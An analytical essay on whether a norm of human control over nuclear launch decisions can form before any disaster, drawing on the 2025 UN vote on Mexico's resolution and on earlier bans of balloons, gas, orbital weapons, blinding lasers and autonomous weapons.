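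In the paragraph explaining their opposition, France, Britain and the United States repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control over all critical actions. The statement dates from 31 October 2025, nine months into Trump's second term, so his administration has renewed the broader promise of 2022, including the part about actions that inform a decision, which American generals have tended to leave vague. The American delegate referred the committee to the statement again three days later.

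India also said that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons, while Pakistan said that only humans *should* take them, which is closer to a norm because it applies to other countries too. Both statements come from diplomats explaining an abstention, and neither is a detailed policy, but they are the kind of explicit declaration that the resolution's preamble calls for.

| State | Vote | Main reason given | On record for human control? |
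|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | Too little about AI's benefits | Yes, repeated with the vote |
| Russia | Against | Premature, undefined and in the wrong forum | Not in its explanation |
| Israel | Against | None | Gave no explanation |
| North Korea | Against | None | Gave no explanation |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other powers, according to RSIS | Yes, in Lima in 2024 |
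| India | Abstained | Complex subject; AI may improve NC3 | Yes, with the vote |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Scope too narrow; practices on secrecy differ | Yes, with the vote |

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people must make or control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the excuses that governments make, so they would count these statements as evidence of a norm.

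The separate votes on parts of the text support the same conclusion. The requests came from among the United States, Britain, France and Russia. The Assembly kept the preamble's paragraph about technical failures by 104 votes to 7, and the paragraph that put the subject on the next agenda by 104 to 8. There was no separate vote on the first paragraph, which demanded human control. Pakistan voted in committee for both disputed passages, so one nuclear-armed state wanted the Assembly to continue the discussion.

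The speeches show that six governments consider the principle respectable enough to endorse in public, but they are not evidence about secret programmes. A government that secretly wanted to automate its launch decisions would have been unlikely to ask for a recorded vote on human control, because voting no would have exposed it. Governments can also endorse a principle in committee without acting on it.

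If the nuclear-armed states accept the principle, they may object to other countries defining it. Russia came close to saying so when it proposed talks mainly among nuclear-armed states. RSIS similarly thinks the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. ORF believes they were avoiding future commitments that might constrain their strategy.

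Distrust of outsiders fits France and Britain well, since they accepted the Assembly's text on military AI in general but opposed the one on nuclear command. It fits the United States less well. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a similar general text in 2024 but opposed the 2025 one, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That is an objection to international rules on AI, whoever writes them. The United States also often voted no that autumn. It cast the committee's only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, so its vote on Mexico's text is weak evidence of its view on launch decisions.

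The nuclear powers also want to use AI in the systems that the resolution covers. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a research group, compared how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss the subject, and ORF reproduces the comparison. The aims in the American sources are better attack assessment and decision support, while the Chinese sources stress strategic early warning and the Russian ones include help with planning retaliation. The resolution forbids none of this. But a rule about the whole system, unlike one about only the final decision, gives outsiders grounds to ask how much control a person has over each tool.

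The best explanation combines the last two motives. Most nuclear-armed governments accept that a person must make the launch decision, but they want to decide for themselves what this requires of the systems around that person. Russia, Israel and North Korea may not accept that a person must decide. Their silence does not show that they reject the principle, but three of the nine nuclear-armed states is a large share when any one of them could cause the disaster.

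### Whose rule is it?

Mexico's supporters have good reason not to leave the definition to the nuclear powers, because fallout and the collapse of trade would reach countries that had no part in the decision to launch. South Africa made a related argument to the committee about nuclear weapons in general, saying it was unjustifiable for states that had renounced them to bear the consequences, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*. The nuclear powers could also easily reinterpret their promises if only they could define the terms. In a wider forum, a government that quietly moved from controlling its warning software to only supervising it would at least face questions.

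The nine nuclear-armed states can answer that only they know how their systems work and only they can put a rule into practice. Small meetings have also produced results. Two leaders agreed on a sentence in Lima, and three allies on a broader one in 2022, while the Assembly took months to produce a text that none of the nine supported. Giving outsiders details could also help an enemy find weaknesses.

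Governments have good reason to keep secret how a warning network is wired, but that hardly justifies withholding a one-sentence policy that a person will decide whether to launch. Six of the governments have already stated this policy publicly.

### Treaty meetings and campaigns in 2026

The resolution directed further work to treaty meetings, and two treaties had review conferences in 2026. The larger is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have promised to negotiate disarmament. Its conferences have the advantage that all five attend as members, alongside the countries that want more from them. France, Britain and the United States had used the previous conference, in 2022, to publish their promise of human control.

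The conferences also have two weaknesses. They work by consensus, so a single member can block a final document, as Russia did in 2022. And India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, while North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Pakistan told the First Committee that it was not bound by any conclusions of these conferences. Even a unanimous text on human control would therefore commit only five of the nine nuclear-armed states, and four of those have already made promises. The fifth is Russia, whose commitment would add the most but which has shown that it will block a text.

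People outside government took up the cause too. In July 2026 Nobel laureates held an assembly at Castel Gandolfo, the site of the popes' summer residence near Rome. Laureates and churches are typical norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because they have prestige, an audience and no weapons programme to protect. They can make a promise better known, so that withdrawing it would hurt a government more, but they cannot inspect a command system.

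The campaign group Reaching Critical Will publishes the outcome of every text and records which delegations explained their votes, which makes it easier to hold diplomats to what they said the year before. In 2025 it reported that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and quoted Mozambique's warning that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare". Klare reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that September that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Because no disaster has happened yet, campaigners have to rely on speeches like these rather than on photographs of the injured, which the land-mine campaign used.

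On 4 December 2026, the ban treaty's 75 member states called for human control over nuclear weapons at their review conference, which the nuclear-armed states did not attend.

Their absence was predictable, and it limits what the call can achieve. France, Britain and the United States had told the First Committee a year earlier that they "do not accept any argument" that the ban treaty contributes to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice. Pakistan and Israel took the same position, and India said the treaty did not bind it. The call therefore comes from a conference held under a treaty whose authority these nuclear-armed states had already rejected. If human control becomes known as a ban treaty demand, governments that dislike the treaty may also hesitate to repeat a principle they already hold. Mexico avoided that problem in 2025 by keeping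 the treaty out of its resolution.

### A norm spreading, with a split over its scope

The 118 states that voted yes are more than 60 per cent of all states, so by count the norm is well past Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third. But a government gives up very little by voting yes if it has no nuclear weapons and does not want any. Support from Malta or Kiribati adds to the pressure on other states but does not make an automated launch any less likely.

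The nine critical states all withheld their votes, but their speeches show they are less united than this suggests. The narrow rule that a person must decide is spreading. Before November 2024, only the three Western powers had stated it clearly, and within a year China, India and Pakistan had joined them. India and Pakistan did so because Mexico's draft resolution, which neither supported, obliged them to explain their positions.

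The split is over the wider rule, which covers the whole command system and asks governments to publish what they are doing. The nuclear-armed states have given the Assembly almost nothing on this, and some supporters of the resolution are losing patience. Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in its title, saying that the risks are real. If Mexico strengthens the text to satisfy such allies, it will probably lose the support of Japan and perhaps Australia. Weakening the text is also difficult, because Egypt has already criticized concessions that fail to win votes.

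This judgement rests mainly on the votes and speeches of late 2025, which are also the baseline for any vote in the Assembly's 81st session. A few more or fewer supporters would mean little. A yes vote from China, India or Pakistan would be the first from any nuclear-armed state, and an abstention by France and Britain would show that their objection had been to the drafting. The clearest test would be a separate vote on a paragraph that copied the Lima sentence word for word. The six nuclear-armed states that have already said the same thing would have to support it or explain why they could not, and the other three, Russia, Israel and North Korea, would have to take a position.

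## The argument that a norm needs a disaster first

Six nuclear-armed states have said that a person must make or control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and saying so has cost them little. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the rule would hold once a government had a strong reason to break it. The sceptic's argument has three premises:

1. Restraint on a weapon lasts only if the weapon carries a stigma.
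2. A weapon acquires a stigma only when people see vivid evidence of the suffering it causes.
3. AI-controlled launch has caused no suffering, so there is no such evidence.

If the premises are true, no lasting norm can form before a disaster. Governments could keep making declarations, but they would drop them as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

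### Evidence for the sceptic

The best-known restraint on any weapon came after a disaster. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces how the nuclear taboo, the belief that no state may use nuclear weapons first, grew after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Eisenhower administration fought the taboo, and in October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". That month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues they had to "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons", and spent the next few years attacking what he called a false distinction between nuclear and conventional arms.

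By May 1957 Dulles had concluded that world opinion was not ready to accept the use of nuclear weapons in a local war. If the United States used them, he said, others would see it as "a ruthless military power". Neither Dulles nor Eisenhower shared the taboo, but they gave way because others did. A stigma can restrain even a leader who sees nothing wrong with the weapon.

Finnemore and Sikkink's idea that a short causal chain helps a norm comes from *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's study of cross-border campaigns. According to *New human rights issues*, Keck and Sikkink also found that victims who win outside support have usually suffered death, torture or discrimination at the hands of a state.

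The causal chain from AI to nuclear disaster is short only in the simplest case, where a machine launches a weapon that destroys a city. If a model's false warning leads a president to order a strike, the chain is longer and everyone can blame the president, so even a disaster might not discredit the software.

Napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns, is an example of how vivid evidence can turn people against a weapon. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, traced napalm through newspapers and diplomatic records from 1945 to 1980. During the Korean War, the press mentioned it almost daily in neutral reports on the fighting. It had been in the news for nearly two years before churches, civic groups and letter-writers condemned it, provoked by an article that described a napalm victim in detail.

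Opponents of the Vietnam War took up the issue again, and in 1972 newspapers printed the photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack at Trang Bang. In 1980 a UN conference agreed to ban using incendiary weapons against civilians, and against military targets among concentrations of civilians. The United States had used napalm heavily in Vietnam and was reluctant to agree. According to one account that Rosert quotes, other governments "shamed the U.S., and maybe the Soviet Union too, into a concession".

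### Restraint without stigma

Leaders may keep control of nuclear weapons because they want it. In 1946 Truman refused to let the armed forces have custody of atomic bombs. He gave them to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept sole authority over their use. Public disgust does not explain his decision, since about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. In the 1960s, American officials introduced electronic locks to prevent unauthorised launches, although no such launch had happened.

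Both measures, which Tannenwald describes, were rules about who may decide to use nuclear weapons. They are therefore closer precedents for human control than the taboo on using the weapons at all. A president who won't let a general fire without permission has much the same reason not to let a computer program do so.

The sceptic can reply that Truman had already seen what the bomb did. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he had received reports and photographs, and he ordered a halt to atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Tannenwald thinks Truman's later caution came partly from this experience. The electronic locks are a better counterexample because they guarded against something officials had only imagined.

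The political scientist Scott Sagan objects more broadly. He calls the long record of non-use a tradition, and attributes it more to material interests and worries about setting a precedent than to a taboo that leaders have internalised. If he is right, the sceptic's main example of stigma is an example of prudence. Tannenwald answers that leaders described the restraint as an obligation and felt constrained by a taboo. Dulles's complaints support Tannenwald. His fear for his country's reputation was prudent, but that reputation was at risk because other people thought nuclear use was wrong.

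Self-interest can therefore lead leaders to adopt a restraint, but it is less reliable at making them keep it. A leader who expects to survive an attack has a strong reason to keep the launch decision, but one who expects to die in the first few minutes may prefer to delegate it, as both superpowers did to some extent during the Cold War. Other people's opinion of delegating would matter then, if they had already formed one.

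Habit may also create obligation. Tannenwald argues that each crisis in which the United States did not use nuclear weapons, such as those in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait, made it harder to use them in the next. This worked because everyone could see that a nuclear-armed government had a chance to use its weapons and did not. Another year without an AI launch sets a much weaker precedent, because no government has visibly considered one and refused. The Soviet high command came closest when it rejected fully automatic designs for Perimeter, but it did so in secret.

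### Suffering without stigma

Hiroshima does not fit well with the claim that visible suffering creates stigma. Only pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested at first, and the public remained fairly untroubled until the early 1950s. One reason is that Americans did not know the full effects of the bomb. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built it, tried to play down the evidence of radiation sickness.

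Mass protest against nuclear weapons began in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test, and Tannenwald attributes the largest demonstrations to fear of fallout. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. In the mid-1950s American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first. Many of these people were worried about what might happen to them and their children, not only about what had happened in Japan.

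The fallout case gives some support to those who hope for a norm in advance, because it shows that fear of a future harm can move the public. But the support is limited, because laboratories could already measure fallout in milk, and AI-controlled launch has left no comparable trace.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, are even harder for the sceptic to explain. They tear people apart, and the bomblets that fail to explode on impact blind and maim people long after a war. American forces used them on a massive scale in Vietnam, alongside napalm. Governments discussed both weapons in the same negotiations in the 1970s, yet they restricted napalm in 1980 and did not ban cluster munitions until 2008.

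Rosert explains the difference by salience, the amount of attention an issue receives. Between 1945 and 1980, napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. The papers reported 14 times as many protests and other mobilising events about napalm, and eight times as many statements blaming someone for using, making or selling it. For both weapons, the attention came before the protests.

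The case against napalm was also easier to make because everyone understands fire. Press coverage made clear how napalm hurt people, while reports on cluster munitions called them destructive without describing the wounds. People who had already heard about napalm in Korea also noticed it sooner in Vietnam. In the negotiations, a Swedish-led group of states first sought to ban both weapons, but after meeting resistance it gave up on cluster munitions and concentrated on proposals with a better chance. Only Mexico kept pressing for a ban on them.

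Rosert's comparison covers just two weapons, and its press data come from two English-language newspapers. Still, it is good evidence that suffering alone is not enough to create a norm. Attention explained the difference between the two outcomes better than the amount of harm did. A long controversy, or a frightening event in which nobody dies, can attract attention without a disaster.

Campaigners needed this much attention because governments were determined to keep napalm. Opponents of a ban brought studies to the conference to show how well the weapon worked. Rosert therefore limits the theory to norms that start outside governments, meet official resistance and raise ethical questions more than technical ones.

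The narrow rule that a person must decide on nuclear use doesn't fit this description well. Presidents and ministers announced it, and no government openly argues that a machine should decide, so public outrage may be less necessary, at least for getting the rule accepted. The wider rule, which covers warning and planning systems, does meet official resistance, but it is so technical that outrage would be hard to arouse.

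### Borrowed disgrace

A new prohibition can also draw on the stigma of an older one. Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the land-mine campaign, calls this *grafting*. Campaigners argued that mines broke the existing rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, because a mine explodes whether a civilian or a soldier steps on it. They did not have to persuade governments that killing civilians was wrong.

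American officials worried about grafting as soon as they had the atomic bomb. Poison gas was already condemned, and Franklin Roosevelt had called it "terrible and inhumane" in 1943. In the Franck report of June 1945, scientists on the bomb project suggested that public opinion might one day rule out atomic bombs as it had gas. Tannenwald thinks officials played down radiation sickness because they feared this comparison. In 1948 a UN commission made the comparison official by putting atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons into a single category, "weapons of mass destruction", which also included any future weapon of similar destructive effect.

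In the late 1970s, the stigma against nuclear weapons extended to the neutron bomb, which no army had ever used. It would have produced less blast and heat than an ordinary nuclear warhead but more radiation. Tannenwald considers it hardly more inhumane than the rest of the American arsenal. Opponents feared it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and Jimmy Carter decided not to go ahead with it after a public outcry.

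Opponents of AI launch decisions could use the same argument, that automation makes nuclear war more likely. This would draw on the horror behind the nuclear taboo, but it would not explain why a machine's decision to launch is worse than a president's. For that, campaigners can add the idea that machines should not kill people on their own authority. The stigma against such killing is much newer than the nuclear taboo, and it is less secure because armed forces want autonomous weapons for conventional war.

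Older norms can also delay new ones. HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a project page from a peace research institute in Frankfurt, describes Rosert's theory that banning one weapon may help another escape a ban. On this account, the norms against incendiary weapons and anti-personnel mines delayed the one against cluster munitions. In the final negotiations of 1978–80, delegates were so busy with the details of the other proposals that they had no capacity left to revive the one on cluster munitions. Yet the mine ban later became a model for banning cluster munitions, according to *Banning Evil*, an article on the 2008 treaty.

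Officials could read the wording that Biden and Xi accepted in Lima in two ways. They might cite it as grounds for human control of the warning systems too, reasoning that a badly misinformed president is not really in control. Or they might infer that everything before the decision can be automated, because the rule mentions only the decision. American policy is closer to the second reading, since Congress has encouraged AI in early warning.

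### Who decides what becomes a cause

Many cruel weapons remain legal because no influential organisation has campaigned against them. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) observes that campaigns since the early 1990s have led to bans on several weapons, while at least as many comparable weapons have escaped scrutiny. Carpenter attributes much of this to the choices of a few highly connected organisations. The blog post *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* names the study's cases. The leading organisations had taken up land mines and blinding lasers, but in 2011 they were not seriously considering norms against depleted uranium ammunition or autonomous weapons.

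Campaigners soon took up the issue of autonomous weapons. In *The Politics of Advocacy* (World Politics Review), Carpenter recounts that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had warned about these weapons since 2004, but other campaigners virtually ignored it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, one of the best-known human rights organisations, published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine prominent groups had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 30 organisations attended its London conference the following April.

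Fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so they had killed no one, and few members of the public had heard of them. Depleted uranium had by then reportedly harmed the health of thousands of people in war zones, but it did not get a campaign on this scale. The episode is strong evidence that activists can organise before there are victims. It is weaker evidence that a norm can form that early, because a campaign can attract dozens of organisations without changing what any army does.

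After systematically examining potentially inhumane weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross put both napalm and cluster munitions on the agenda in the 1970s. Rosert found that the UN secretaries-general followed public opinion and took up only napalm. The Red Cross could therefore adopt a cause that the public had barely noticed, but it could not get governments to act on it.

Humanitarian groups might hesitate to make AI launch decisions a main cause because, like Mexico, they worry about seeming to accept nuclear weapons under human control. Leaders have already endorsed the narrow rule, so campaigners may be more useful defending it than introducing it.

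### Disasters that did not quite happen

AI-controlled launch has caused no suffering, but people also learn from near misses. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without a nuclear attack, but Tannenwald calls it a shock that helped convince both superpowers they could not find security alone. They later set up a hotline between their leaders and negotiated arms control agreements. By 1962, though, the nuclear taboo had already largely prevailed over rival views, so the crisis strengthened an existing norm.

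Nuclear false alarms are less clear-cut evidence about AI, because those of June 1980 can reassure people as easily as alarm them. Governments also kept many such incidents secret, and these could not create a stigma while the public didn't know about them.

### What each theory predicts

Applied to AI and nuclear launch, the theories lead to different expectations, and the evidence could contradict each of them.

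| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptical argument | Bans made before any harm covered weapons that armed forces did not want, or collapsed once they wanted them | An advance ban on a useful weapon that held under pressure |
| Sagan on prudence | Governments keep people in control for as long as it suits them, whatever they have promised | A government that wants to automate its launch decision but refrains because others would condemn it |
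| Keck and Sikkink on causal chains | A rule against machines launching weapons gains support more easily than a rule about warning software | Equal support for both rules |
| Rosert on attention | Events that the press covers widely and repeatedly strengthen the norm; secret near misses and brief stories do little | A norm that grows stronger while the public ignores it |
| Price on grafting | Successful advance bans extended older prohibitions, and people condemn AI launch by comparing it with things they already condemn | A successful advance ban with no older prohibition behind it |
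| HSFK on permissive effects | Agreement on the launch decision makes it harder to restrict AI in warning and planning | Governments that build on the narrow rule to reach a wider one |
| Carpenter on influential organisations | Campaigning grows when a well-connected organisation adopts the cause, with or without a new incident | A large campaign that grows without any such organisation |

Advance bans on weapons that nobody wanted would fit both the sceptical argument and Sagan's account, so we cannot use them to choose between the two. The most informative cases are weapons that an army wanted but gave up before they had hurt anyone.

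## Weapons restricted before they did harm

Governments have restricted several weapons before those weapons had killed many people, and some before they had killed anyone. This section compares the cases by whether anyone had been hurt, what made the danger easy to imagine, what states gave up, whether they could check on one another, and whether the rule held.

### Balloons and gas in 1899

In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met in The Hague at the Russian tsar's invitation and agreed, among other things, not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The danger was easy to picture because armies had used balloons for observation for a century. Bombs carried by balloon had done little harm by then. Austrian troops besieging Venice in 1849 had released unmanned balloons carrying bombs, and the wind had blown some of them back.

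A committee at first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, a US Army captain, asked for a five-year limit. He argued that nobody could steer a balloon, so its bombs would hit soldiers and civilians by chance, but that a better aircraft might one day strike accurately and shorten a war. The conference accepted the limit. In effect, governments gave up the weapon only for as long as it didn't work. India made a similar argument when it abstained on Mexico's resolution in 2025.

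The ban lapsed in 1905. By the time governments met in The Hague again in 1907, both the first Zeppelin and the Wright brothers had flown. The second conference renewed the ban, but France, Germany, Russia and Japan did not sign it, and it applied only when every country fighting in a war had joined it. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, and by January 1915 German airships were bombing English towns. Violations would have been easy to detect, but the countries that expected to need aircraft had stayed out of the ban.

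The 1899 conference also banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had them. The American delegate Alfred Mahan refused to support the ban, saying it made no sense to be squeamish about gas when torpedoes could drown a whole crew at night. Germany joined the ban, but in April 1915 it released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its defenders argued that the ban covered only shells.

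In 1925 governments banned all use of gas in war, and that ban has held much better than the 1899 rule, though several governments have broken it. Richard Price, who described grafting in the land-mine campaign, argues in a history of chemical weapons that the failed 1899 rule mattered because it had already marked gas as a separate and disreputable kind of weapon. When gas injured more than a million soldiers, people already had a reason to treat it differently from high explosive. An advance rule can therefore shape what people learn from a disaster even if it doesn't prevent one, but a nuclear disaster would kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it.

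### Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them elsewhere in space, which no state had done. But people had some idea of what nuclear weapons could do there, because in July 1962 the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test put out streetlights in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away, and its radiation crippled several satellites, including Britain's first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had also boasted of rockets that could reach the United States from any direction.

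Neither superpower lost much by agreeing to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, costs more and is less accurate than a missile in a silo, and may be harder for its owner to control. In September 1962 a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote calling on all states to refrain from doing so, and the treaty made the ban binding in 1967. The non-binding text came first, and the superpowers then wrote the binding one themselves, which is roughly the sequence that supporters of human control over nuclear launch would like to see.

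The treaty allows members to visit one another's bases on the Moon but has no provision for inspecting satellites. Its wording also left room for a missile that the Soviet Union deployed from the late 1960s until 1983, which would enter a low orbit and come down on its target before completing a circuit. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said this did not breach the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit and the Soviet tests carried no nuclear warheads. A government that had promised to keep launch decisions in human hands would be exploiting a similar gap if it switched on an automatic launch system and called that the human decision.

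No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the Outer Space Treaty banned it in 1967, and all nine nuclear-armed states have joined the treaty. The most serious challenge to the ban came in 2024, when American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable a large share of the satellites on which American forces depend, so the weapon may be more attractive to Russia now than it was to the Soviet Union in 1967.

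The Seabed Treaty of 1971 applied the same idea to the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal strip. Again, nobody had been hurt when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, warned the General Assembly in 1967 that the seabed could become the next site of an arms race. Military planners had studied fixing missiles to the seabed, but submarines, which the treaty did not restrict, could already hide missiles underwater and move them. Members may observe one another's activities and ask for an inspection if they remain suspicious. As far as anyone knows, no member has broken the rule, though few have had a reason to.

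### Rainmaking in Vietnam

A 1977 treaty bans the hostile use of techniques that change the environment, such as steering storms or setting off earthquakes. Most of these techniques did not exist, and still don't, but the United States had already used cloud seeding in the Vietnam War. Between 1967 and 1972 its aircraft flew about 2,600 missions over the supply routes that ran through Laos into South Vietnam, in the hope that extra rain would turn them to mud. Journalists revealed the operation in 1971 and 1972, and the Pentagon confirmed it to the Senate in 1974. American intelligence thought rainfall might have risen by up to 30 per cent in some places. Nobody established whether the operation had killed anyone.

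The treaty therefore followed limited use and an unknown amount of harm, and a leak helped bring it about. Newspaper reports made weather warfare seem real, and people could then imagine the superpowers directing hurricanes. The Senate called for a ban in 1973, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts.

Members of the Environmental Modification Convention gave up little, because it bans only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The negotiators took this to mean effects covering several hundred square kilometres, lasting months or about a season, or seriously harming people or resources. Mexico objected that this threshold implied smaller operations were acceptable. On a generous reading, even the rainmaking over Laos might have fallen below it. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where each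 of the five permanent members has a veto. No state has lodged a complaint, which may mean that the rule works or that there has been nothing to complain about.

### Blinding lasers

When governments banned the use of blinding laser weapons in 1995, armies had already built them, and at least two armies were preparing to use or sell them. Blinding lasers are therefore the most informative case on whether states will give up something they want.

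The eye is unusually vulnerable to lasers because its lens focuses the beam onto the retina, making the light about 100,000 times more intense. A beam too weak to burn the skin can destroy the retina before the victim blinks, and doctors cannot repair the damage. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so the parts for a weapon were already common. Britain sent lasers with its ships to the Falklands in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots, and in 1991 the United States sent two armoured vehicles to the Gulf War with lasers for disabling enemy optics. Neither country used them.

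Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but few governments were interested. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against people would be lawful. So the International Committee of the Red Cross convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. It invited eye surgeons, psychologists, laser scientists, military officers and lawyers, and asked each group about its own field. The questions included whether a portable laser could blind someone a kilometre away, whether surgeons could treat the injury, and what happens to adults who suddenly lose their sight.

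The answers were that laser weapons were feasible, that the damage they did was permanent, and that goggles would protect soldiers only if they knew which wavelength the enemy was using. People perceive mostly through sight, and many who lose it as adults become severely depressed. The meetings also covered the best argument for the weapons, that it is better to be blind than dead. The Red Cross replied that armies would use lasers in addition to guns, not instead of them. Most soldiers wounded by conventional weapons survive, and many recover, but nearly everyone hit in the eyes by such a laser would be blind for life.

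The campaign against blinding lasers had few victims to point to. Doctors knew the injury from accidents in laboratories and on training grounds, and there were unconfirmed reports that lasers had burned the eyes of Iranian soldiers during the war with Iraq. The campaign did not need many more victims, because anyone can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes. Opponents of napalm were helped in a similar way, because everyone understands fire. Organisations of blinded veterans could also describe what life would be like for victims, even though other weapons had injured their members.

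In the spring of 1995, a Chinese state company offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, advertising in its brochure that the device could injure eyes two to three kilometres away. Meanwhile, the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser. Human Rights Watch published an account of American programmes that May, and members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon.

On 1 September the secretary of defense, William Perry, reversed the American position. The United States would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a ban. Self-interest probably mattered as much as sympathy. American troops and pilots rely heavily on sight and optical equipment, so a cheap blinding weapon that any army could buy would have hurt them more than most. The Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

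Governments adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October 1995, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that had restricted napalm in 1980. The conference had met mainly to deal with land mines and was failing to agree on them, so delegates had an extra reason to want a success.

The protocol prohibits only the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, not their development or manufacture. It allows lasers that dazzle for a few seconds, range-finders, and weapons aimed at optical equipment, even if they happen to blind the person looking through it. States therefore kept nearly all the military benefits of lasers and gave up one use of them. The protocol provides for no inspections. Blinded soldiers would be evidence of a breach, but an accused government could say that it had aimed at their optical equipment.

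More than 100 states have joined the ban on blinding laser weapons, including the United States in 2009. Armies have still used lasers in ways that come close to what it prohibits. American soldiers in Iraq used dazzling lasers at checkpoints and accidentally injured the eyes of some fellow soldiers. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at an American aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen. China denied it. But no army is known to have permanently blinded enemy soldiers as a method of war, even though powerful lasers have become much cheaper.

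It is partly true that the major armies had little need for the weapon, but the US Army had wanted its laser enough to develop it and defend its legality, and China wanted customers for its own. Both dropped a working weapon within a few years. The case shows that states can renounce a moderately useful weapon in response to expert testimony and a few injuries, but not that they would renounce a very useful one.

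### The campaign that copied the laser ban

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, hoped to repeat this success. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, it called for "a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using them, according to Robohub's *Stopping the deployment of “killer robots”* (2013). A year later governments started discussing these weapons under the convention that contains the laser protocol. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016) recounts that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 warning of an arms race. By 2016 the convention's members had held three informal meetings of experts, nearly as many as the Red Cross had needed for lasers.

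*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) argues that the campaign against autonomous weapons had a strategy that was unlikely to work, because it was modelled on earlier humanitarian successes and had not been adapted to autonomous weapons. The paper compares these weapons with blinding lasers and land mines, looking at the nature of each issue, the actors involved and the institutions in which governments negotiated.

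One difference is that lasers and mines are objects that a treaty can define, a photographer can photograph and an army can destroy, while autonomy is something a weapon does. The same drone may operate autonomously on one mission and not on the next, depending on its software settings. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary by Rosert's Hamburg institute, IFSH, concludes that governments therefore cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category. Rosert and Sauer would instead require meaningful human control over the critical functions in selecting and attacking a target. This would oblige governments to keep people doing certain tasks, whatever the equipment.

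Blinding lasers are also less useful to an army than autonomy. An army that gives them up loses one way of hurting soldiers it can already shoot. Autonomy could speed up everything from air defence to submarine hunting, so a ban on it would affect most of what a modern military plans to buy.

The campaign's main legal argument also has a flaw. Like the case against land mines, it holds that the weapons cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this implies the weapons become acceptable once they can make the distinction. Software is improving, although a mine will never be able to do this. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first, because the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person does not weaken as the machine gets better.

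This criticism applies directly to nuclear launch. The case against using AI there often rests on its errors, which are a good reason for caution today. But if a later system proved more accurate than the officers who assess warnings, a government that had accepted human control only because of those errors would have a respectable reason to drop it. The rule therefore needs a justification that would still hold if AI became more accurate than people.

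Dignity is a weaker basis for this norm than for one against drones, since it is hard to see how a city's inhabitants would die with more dignity if a president rather than a program ordered its destruction. Responsibility seems a stronger basis, because a decision that could kill millions ought to belong to someone who can refuse it, explain it and answer for it.

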